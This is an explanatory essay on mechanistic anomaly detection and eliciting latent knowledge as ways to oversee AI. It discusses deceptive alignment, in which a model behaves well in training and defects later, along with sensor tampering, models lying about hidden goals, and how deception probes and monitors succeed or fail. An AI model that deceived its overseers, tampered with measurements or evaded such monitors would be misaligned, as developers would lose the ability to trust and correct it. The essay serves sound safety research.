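# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a substitute for defining deception and goals

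## The proposal and the problem it answers

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way to oversee AI systems. It would flag a model's output when the computation behind it differs from what explained the model's behaviour on a set of trusted examples. Paul Christiano described the idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded. He hoped the method could catch AI systems that deceive their developers or tamper with the instruments that monitor them, even if no one had yet defined deception, goals or intent.

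### Why good behaviour in training can mislead

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through a procedure called gradient descent, rather than writing the network's rules themselves. They run the network on many examples, score its outputs with a formula called the loss, which is high when the outputs are bad, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions, the network performs well on the examples, but often nobody can say how it does so.

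The loss depends only on the network's outputs during training. Suppose every photograph of a cow in the training set also contains grass. A network that detects cows and a network that detects grass will score equally well, and the difference appears only when someone shows them a cow on a beach. Researchers call such an input out of distribution because it is unlike the training inputs.

Deceptive alignment is a more worrying version of the same gap. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves an aim that it will later pursue against its developers. In ARC's example, developers train a network to predict videos, but it selects whatever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, accurate predictions serve that aim, because training would eliminate an inaccurate predictor. After deployment, the network might defect by giving deliberately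 wrong answers that assist a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips. No training example separates this network from an honest predictor, because both predict the videos correctly. More testing may not help. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI systems are already aware when developers are evaluating them, and that a system that simply wanted the widest possible deployment would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation.

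Sensor tampering means making the measurements look good without making the thing they measure good. An ordinary search for plans that score well can produce it, even without a hidden aim.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to illustrate sensor tampering. The building's sensors and machinery guard a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs it. A trained network, the predictor, takes in the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches for the action sequence whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

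Some action sequences stop the robber, while others let the robber replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predicted videos look the same and get the same ratings. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat any number of cameras. They also thought it dangerous to depend on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

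They built instead on the observation that the predictor must take the tampering into account to predict what a camera will show once the camera no longer shows the room. In that sense the network "knows" about the tampering, although nothing in the video reveals it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about the world when the sensors would mislead a human. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) limited the goal to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers that the model knows. One example is "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", which concerns a physical object and can be answered without deciding what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

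The obvious method is to add a second output to the network, a "reporter" that answers questions, and to train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. This can fail because two very different reporters would fit the training data. One translates the predictor's internal representation of the situation into human terms. The other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and outputs that. Their answers match when people judge correctly, but the second reporter repeats people's mistakes when the video fools them. If the training answers contain errors, the second reporter gets a lower loss because it reproduces them. In early 2022, ARC could describe a failure of this general sort for every training strategy it had thought of.

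Mechanistic anomaly detection takes a different approach to the vault. Developers first collect a reference set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and they are confident that it is really there. They then look for an explanation, in terms of the network's weights and inputs, of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. If the predictor models physics in detail, the explanation might be that a stable arrangement of atoms reflects light into the camera in the same way from one frame to the next. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, the detector checks whether that explanation still accounts for the forecast.

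If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made a matching object, not because an arrangement of atoms stayed in place. If the robber instead tampers with the camera, it no longer records light from the pedestal. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. Atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances are too weak to break it, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to produce the same arrangement again. Christiano suspected that a thief cannot steal the diamond and leave it on camera for the normal reason. He thought an action that did preserve the normal reason could plausibly count as not stealing.

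Mechanistic anomaly detection flags unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. A model may process an odd input in its usual way, or an innocuous one in a way it never has before. Christiano therefore thought the method might also catch a deceptively aligned model when it defects, even if the input looked normal to a person.

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require anyone to list the ways to steal a diamond or to define deception. It does need a reference set free or almost free of tampering, and a usable notion of explanation. ARC said in 2022 that it had no adequate notion of explanation, and it put most of its hope in heuristic arguments, a form of reasoning that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a correlation.

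### Concepts first, or algorithms first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another nonprofit, has argued that the concepts have to come first. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, described its work as "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where one can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Infinity, for example, confused even the best mathematicians in 1700, but it need not confuse a student today because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming" were still confused concepts, and cited his own difficulty in explaining them as evidence. For instance, some dangers seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world. A program that plays Go reasons only about a board, whereas a hunter-gatherer who pictures a forest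 full of spirits is reasoning about the world, even if the picture is muddled, and Soares could not say what makes the difference. People can build powerful systems despite this confusion. Evolution selected for reproduction without any model of what it was doing, and produced people who use birth control. Gradient descent could similarly produce a capable system whose internal targets differ from the ones its developers selected for. The more powerful the system, the more precisely developers need to aim it, and Soares held that they could not yet even state the problem precisely. By this argument, nobody should trust a deception detector until someone can say what it means for a network to have an aim.

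In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) started from ordinary machine learning and alternated between proposing a training algorithm that might yield an aligned model and looking for any plausible story in which it produced an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story was enough to reject the algorithm, even if the events in it were unlikely. He set this strict standard because most safety techniques depend on what networks happen to learn, which may change as the networks grow, while an algorithm that survives every story should not depend on it. The work can also be faster, since it is often easier to think of one failure than to find out how an algorithm behaves in practice. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. If the search failed, he expected it to produce useful, simple examples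 where misalignment looks inevitable. He conceded that the problem statement was "incredibly imprecise", but compared it to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers began with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and gradually developed formal definitions of security from them.

The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues imagines a game between a "builder", who proposes strategies, and a "breaker", who attacks them. In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person should operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers for training. Say that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training,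 so gradient descent moves away from it. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a human thorough enough to check all hundred. That reporter passes training but would miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to any human, so the builder has to try again. Neither player needs a definition of honesty at any point, because the failures are so blatant.

A commenter on *My research methodology* objected that misalignment is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch in working detail a system that avoids it. Christiano agreed that misalignment was the default in a sense, but said the same of the danger that unzipping a malicious file will make a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger. He argued that well-written software ought to rule this out however the facts about compression turn out. The analogy only partly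 supports his case, because programmers know exactly what it means for a program to record keystrokes, but nobody has an equally exact account of what it means for a network to deceive. MIRI wanted to develop that account first.

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to get around the gap. It is an algorithm for ordinary trained networks, and ARC wanted it to work even in the worst case. It also depends on a conceptual advance, as MIRI would expect, but the missing concept is explanation, which applies to a sorting program as much as to an agent. Christiano and colleagues had already listed clarifying "agency" and defining "honesty" among the problems they were not working on. They expected some of these problems to come up again while solving ELK, and thought it better to address them in a concrete case.

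### From the ELK report to 2026

ARC published the ELK report in December 2021. One of its appendices outlined an early version of the proposal, which was to use the reasons why each reporter gives consistent answers to distinguish the honest one from the one that imitates people. ARC warned that this would probably run into many of the philosophical problems alignment researchers had worked on for years. It was still hopeful, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50 percent.

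Over the following year, ARC moved almost all of its effort to this approach. The November 2022 post, which describes joint work with Mark Xu, divided the task into defining what counts as an explanation, using explanations to detect anomalies, and finding explanations in real networks. ARC thought there was a good chance that the last step would be impossible by any method.

Christiano later worked for the US government, where he was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to his website. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director. The plan he described in *Returning to ARC* is broader than building a detector. ARC would find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to define a better loss. He gave ARC about a 10 percent chance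 of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thought the attempt worthwhile because he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before that point. ARC had done little recent work on the original idea of defining a loss by the causes of sensor readings, because it expected the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

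In the comments on the post, Christiano told a reader that the word "trying" would never appear in the outputs of ARC's system. He added that some philosophical work remained on how to refer to the causes of patterns in our observations, and not only to the observations themselves.

Whether the proposal is worth pursuing depends on three questions. What does a developer gain by learning what is normal instead of defining deception or goals? What is a "reason" for a network's output, and when do two outputs have the same one? Does comparing reasons avoid the need for a theory of agency (a general account of what it means for a system to have beliefs, goals and intentions), or is such a theory still needed to decide which differences between reasons matter?

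## What a definition of deception or of goals would have to supply

To detect deception directly, a developer would need a definition precise enough to apply to a network. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) offers one. It takes a definition from philosophy, that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share, and expresses it in the mathematics of cause and effect. Each part of the definition requires a measurement that is not easy to make in a trained network.

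### Deception in a causal game

Deception can be defined in a structural causal game, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are random, some are agents' decisions, and some are utilities, which the agents try to maximize. In this framework, one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

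*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees that choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, so it is attacked and gets only 1 point. If it defends, the opponent assumes it is probably strong and doesn't attack, and the signaller gets 2 points. The signaller therefore always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat.

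A weak signaller that defends meets all the conditions for deception. In this framework, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. The opponent doesn't attack, which is how it would act after observing that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked after observing that the signaller was weak. So it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The deception is also intentional. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and collect the extra point, so its reason for defending was to prevent the attack.

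The signaller observes whether it is strong or weak but defends either way, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. This satisfies the definition, which only requires that the signaller not believe it is strong. But the test does not detect what the signaller knows, which is what a developer who suspects a network of lying would want to find out.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception by going through every possible setting of the game, which they conceded could become intractable in larger problems. The program takes the proposition as an input, so someone must already suspect what the deception is about. If the target is a person, the developer must also know what that person would have done after observing the truth.

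Intent needs the most complicated test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action also guaranteed the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The formal version compares the expected utility of the agent's actual policy with that of an alternative policy, holding the outcomes in question at the values the actual policy would have produced. The agent intended those outcomes if the alternative does at least as well and holding a smaller set of them fixed would not have been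 enough.

To do this calculation, a developer would need the agent's utility function and the agent's own picture of what causes what, neither of which comes with a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore added a behavioural version, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They proved that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every such intervention and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

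They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. Another user asked it to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. GPT-4 may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention. It may also have recognised the explosive from the start and become cautious only when the user mentioned it explicitly, in which case the intention may have been real. Both explanations fit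 the same behaviour, so the developer would have to look at GPT-4's internal picture of the situation to decide between them.

A deceptively aligned model would make the experiment even harder. To test whether the model behaves well in order to get deployed, developers would have to convince it that they will deploy it whatever it does. If it suspects a trick, it has reason to keep behaving well.

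### Agents and goals

A developer might instead look for goals, and worry if a model has the wrong ones. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

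In one example, a mouse starts on the middle square of three. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right leads to cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30 percent. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, it has adapted to the new consequences of its actions. Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. When its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

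Kenton and colleagues proved that an algorithm based on such experiments finds the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions. The agents must always act optimally. The experimenter must be able to change how every variable depends on its causes, and the agents must be able to learn about these changes. Someone also has to choose the variables beforehand.

A trained network is usually not an agent by this definition, because once its weights are fixed it will not generally adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The agent is the training process, which would have produced a different network in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness. It is less useful for overseeing a deployed network, because the network is what might defect. Language models are a partial exception, since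 they can adapt to new information in a prompt while their weights stay fixed. Ward and colleagues relied on this when they treated GPT-4 as an agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made goal-directedness a matter of degree. They followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For each level of success, it takes the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. It then finds which of these policies best predicts what the system does, and compares it with a random guess. For a single decision with n options,

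MEG = max over π′ of E[ log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

where s is the situation, d is the system's choice, π′ ranges over the as-random-as-possible policies, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best predictor is a policy that also moves towards it 80 percent of the time, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is −0.50. A coin flip gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because the score depends only on how well the cheese's position predicts the mouse's behaviour.

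When the utility function is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of candidates. The developer still has to choose the variables that the goal might concern. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so there is little point in measuring a language model against the text it writes. If the developer leaves out the variable that a system is pursuing, the system's score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also needed to run other policies in the system's environment. They tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares and thought it might be intractable in settings with many dimensions.

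A further limitation of MEG, which matters for deceptive alignment, is that it depends only on what a system does in the situations where someone measures it. ARC's paperclip-seeking predictor and an honest predictor give the same outputs throughout training, so they get the same score there for any utility function. MacDermott and colleagues thought that reverse-engineering a network's algorithms might reveal its goals more reliably, but considered that research too immature to rely on.

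### Learning from labelled deception

Developers can also skip the formal definition and train a detector on examples of deception. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers trained probes on pairs of examples that contrasted honest with deceptive instructions, then tested the probes in other scenarios, including one where a model plays a trading bot and may hide insider trading from its boss.

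On Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B, the probes separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the probes also gave high scores to some texts that were merely about deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that a reader could see the deception in their test data from the transcript or the model's written reasoning, so their work leaves open whether probes can catch a lie that a reader would miss. They also reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the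 threshold, and the share caught fell to 73.2 percent once they corrected it.

A detector of this kind depends on the quality of its labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the labels they need. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. Labeling an example as strategic deception requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. To produce the training data, the developer therefore needs the definition they hoped to skip.

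It is easy to mislabel a model's answer as deceptive. Researchers can train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The answers are misleading, but the model is probably carrying out a trained response, much as an opossum plays dead, and not trying to make Alice believe anything. Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the facility was secure, and added stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and adrenaline. MASK would label the answer dishonest, although it reads like fiction.

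A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Gemini might then be sincere when it says it is Qwen. This casts doubt on a common way to label lies, which assumes that an instruction to deceive didn't change what the model believes. In the data from Liars' Bench that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses, a reply counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it wrongly answered a question that it otherwise gets right.

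Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to get better labels by verifying what the models believed. They trained 13 models to hide something, and checked in the models' written reasoning that they knew what they were hiding. One believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but, when asked, said that it did not know the user's gender. Detectors that relied on activations or on the probabilities of answers had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81–0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but only 0.50–0.65 on lies like these, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning did better, at 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up there. The researchers called the problem circular, because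 proving that a model holds a contrary belief is already a form of lie detection. A test built this way can include only lies that its builders can detect in some setting.

Labels can be ambiguous even when everyone knows the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave models a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit is also the answer the task calls for, so a probe trained only on those conversations might be measuring either one. One model lied to the rival every time, and on those conversations the ally-trained probe ranked the true bits almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit perfectly from the same activations, so the model had neither hidden the truth nor stopped representing it. ARC had met the same difficulty with its two reporters,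 which gave identical answers wherever people judged correctly. Jayabahu could separate truth from the prescribed answer only by adding labelled examples in which the two differed, and in this game those were the conversations that called for a lie.

The most successful recent probes detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, without requiring intent. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) introduced them with a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, up to 152,980 of which were used to train each probe. Most of the dataset's falsehoods contradict something established earlier in the same transcript, and labels of this kind do not depend on which model produced the text. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents secretly pursue a side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents'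 actions. The probes also worked on lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. For five of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, they distinguished true denials from false ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997.

These results weaken the case that label problems will block progress, since labels from easy cases carried over to much harder ones. Researchers still have to say what counts as misconduct or belief. The probes do not cover statements that are true but misleading. To catch sabotage, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question about the agent's conduct, followed by a yes or no, and read the activations there. On long tasks a general question produced false alarms, so they asked whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task. That question specifies the kind of misconduct in advance.

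Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers, while wrongly flagging 2 percent of honest ones. When the system prompt marked the user as a free customer, the probe caught only 2 percent of false denials. They suggested that the persona the model adopts with free customers might "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, whether the denial was a lie depends on whether the persona's belief counts or the model's.

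### What an anomaly detector can leave out

On Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast, Mark Xu of ARC compared anomaly detection to quality control in a factory. A manufacturer may not know every way a widget can be bad, but if the average widget is good, it can measure its widgets and refuse to sell any that are far from average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same approach to a model's reasoning.

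The developer needs a reference set of acceptable behaviour, a usable notion of explanation, and access to the model's weights and activations. They do not need labelled examples of deception, a list of goals the model might have, or a test for intent. They also do not have to guess what the model might be lying about.

Xu assumed that the reference set was clean, but someone still has to judge whether it is. That judgement is about what happened, such as whether the diamond was really in the vault, and people can sometimes check this by looking. It is much harder to check whether Gemini believed that it was Qwen.

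Xu also hoped that one check would cover both deceptive alignment and sensor tampering, which alignment researchers have usually treated as separate problems. A deceptively aligned model stops pursuing good measurements once it can get away with it, whereas a model that tampers with sensors may pursue good measurements all along and find a new way to produce them. In Xu's view, both models have stopped choosing their actions by the mechanism they used in training. A detector could look for that change without checking specifically for deception or hacked sensors, which Xu said might or might not be easier.

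The hope is justified only if bad behaviour usually involves an unusual mechanism and unusual mechanisms do not turn up all the time for innocent reasons. Filan pointed out to Xu that whether this is true depends on what a mechanism is.

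## What counts as a reason

People can mean several things by the reason a model did something. ARC's 2022 post began with a pattern that needs explaining. In its example, a model predicts images of a diamond from several cameras, each a precise arrangement of millions of pixels. The views from different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. This pattern is far too specific to arise by luck.

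### Training history and weights

One explanation, which Christiano suggested calling teleological, is that developers trained the predictor to match reality, and in reality diamonds stay where people leave them. The other, which he suggested calling mechanistic, takes the trained weights as given and explains why this particular computation produces this pattern on inputs of this kind.

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses only the mechanistic explanation. Christiano argued that the weights "screen off" the training process, because anyone who has the weights and the input can compute the output without knowing how the weights were trained. The teleological explanation would also be useless for detecting anomalies. It is equally true of an honest predictor and of ARC's paperclip-seeking one, since developers trained both to match the footage. It is also the same for every input, whether or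 not a robber is about to tamper with the camera.

Two predictors can make the same forecasts and have very different mechanistic explanations. ARC's detailed physics model relies on light and atoms, while a simpler predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that their properties last. ARC wanted a weaker kind of explanation than a proof. It did not expect anyone to prove from the physics model's weights that a diamond present now will probably be present later.

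Philosophers make a related distinction between the reason for which an agent acts and the cause of its movement. A woman flips a switch because she wants light, while her finger moves because nerves signal to muscles. Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that reasons are causes too. Someone can have one reason to do something but do it for another, and the reason she acted on is the one that caused the action. Fred Dretske later separated triggering causes from structuring causes. A drop in temperature triggers a thermostat to start the furnace, while the electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why the drop starts the furnace rather than doing something else. Dretske thought beliefs explain behaviour in this second way, since learning connects an internal state to a movement because of what that state indicates. Christiano's mechanistic explanation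 addresses Davidson's question of which cause was at work on a particular occasion. But it takes the wiring as given, so it leaves out the history that, for Dretske, determines what an internal state is about.

### Heuristic arguments

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed a candidate for the weaker kind of explanation. They began with a method mathematicians habitually use, for example to estimate the number of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard, but someone who sees no connection between the two events can multiply their probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. The presumption of independence is to take E[XY] to be E[X] × E[Y] until someone points out a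 correlation.

The estimate is open to revision. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. That and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The same method predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but that prediction must be dropped once someone notices that one of the two numbers must be even.

A heuristic estimator is a program that would make and revise such guesses by fixed rules. It takes a quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It always returns a number, even with no arguments, and changes it as arguments come in, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. In the simplest versions, a heuristic argument is a list of correlations to track.

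A toy example is a network that computes only y = (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of y from the formula, without running the network on examples.

The crudest method, mean propagation, carries only averages through the computation. The average of x₁ + x₂ is 0 + 0 = 0. To square this sum, the method multiplies the average by itself and gets 0 × 0 = 0, which treats the two copies of the sum as independent. The true average is positive, because the square is never negative and is usually positive.

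Covariance propagation also carries variances and covariances (a covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together). It uses two rules here:

Var(x₁ + x₂) = Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) + 2 Cov(x₁, x₂)

E[(x₁ + x₂)²] = (E[x₁ + x₂])² + Var(x₁ + x₂)

Without any information about how x₁ and x₂ are related, their covariance is presumed to be 0. The variance of their sum is then 1 + 1 = 2, so the estimate for y is also 2. If we then learn that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, their covariance becomes 1, the variance of the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the estimate rises to 4. This is correct, since y = (2x₁)² = 4x₁² and x₁² averages 1.

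The calculation also divides the result into parts. Each input's variance contributes 1, and the correlation between them contributes 2. ARC hoped to use divisions like this to decide how much of a network's behaviour each mechanism accounts for. A correct total is not enough for this, because a method can reach it while leaving out parts that cancel. If x₂ were always −x₁, the average of y would be 0, which is what mean propagation gave. But mean propagation would leave out both the variances, which contribute 2, and the correlation, which contributes −2.

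Tracking every pair of quantities in a computation with n steps takes time proportional to n². A sparse version tracks only the pairs on a list, which serves as the argument, and sets the other covariances to zero. Cumulant propagation extends the method to relationships among three or more quantities. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applied it to multilayer perceptrons (simple layered networks) with random weights. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network to imitate a random one, calculating the loss by propagating means and covariances instead of averaging over sampled inputs. The small network learned to match some of the random network's features. The calculated loss was slightly off in a consistent direction, while the sampled loss was right on average but varied from sample to sample. A detector would need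 to explain the structure that training puts into a network, and random weights have none of it.

### Why an estimate might explain anything

If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 on most inputs. Christiano and colleagues considered such a test more convincing than a heuristic argument, because the tester can't have overlooked a key consideration. But the test does not show why the circuit outputs 1, and it would give the same result if someone had scrambled the circuit to hide how it works. They called reasoning from samples inductive. Deductive reasoning works forward from the circuit's definition to its behaviour, as a proof does. They thought it could reveal the reason for the behaviour even without a proof's certainty.

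ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how strict this distinction is. Suppose a simple heuristic argument suggests that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for large n, because the tests establish only 100 of the 2ⁿ outputs and give no structural reason to expect the rest to be similar. This strictness suits the problem of deceptive alignment, where good behaviour in tests proves little.

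A deduction can still be a poor explanation. Someone could prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by checking all 2ⁿ inputs, but each of the 2ⁿ steps would then seem to work out by coincidence, and the result would be as surprising as before. Christiano and colleagues suggested scoring an explanation π of a phenomenon φ by something like

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|

where the first term is higher when the explanation makes the phenomenon more probable, and |π| is the explanation's length. They did not think this exact formula was right, because some steps in an argument are more surprising than others. The idea behind it is that an explanation should leave less to be surprised about than there was at the start.

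Christiano and colleagues also listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and knew of no estimator that had all six. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and its estimates should be consistent with anything that someone has proved. Cumulant propagation lacks the second of these properties. An example has three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where X and Y have covariance 0.9 and so do Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to 0 and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although the average of a square cannot be negative. A better guess is that X and Z are related through Y, with covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For relationships among more than two quantities, Christiano and colleagues did not know how to make such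 corrections without an exponential increase in computing time.

It is also unclear whether every regularity has a reason. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that for every mathematical expression there is a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. Christiano and colleagues had offered evidence for this from the history of mathematics. Chebyshev observed in 1853 that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1, and mathematicians found a heuristic argument for this, probably many decades later. If the principle were false, a network might predict diamonds for no reason that anyone could state, and a detector would have nothing to compare new cases with.

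None of this requires an explanation that people can read. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the goal as a mathematical kind of explanation rather than one in natural language. In *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm will use it. So the normal reason for a forecast, unlike the reasons people give each other, may be something nobody can ever state, even if a program can check whether it still applies.

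### Causal scrubbing

ARC thought that causal scrubbing, another notion of explanation, developed by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, might serve equally well and run into similar difficulties. *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which of its activations someone could replace without changing its behaviour. Researchers test the claim by replacing those activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present the method as a way to quantify how good such an explanation is.

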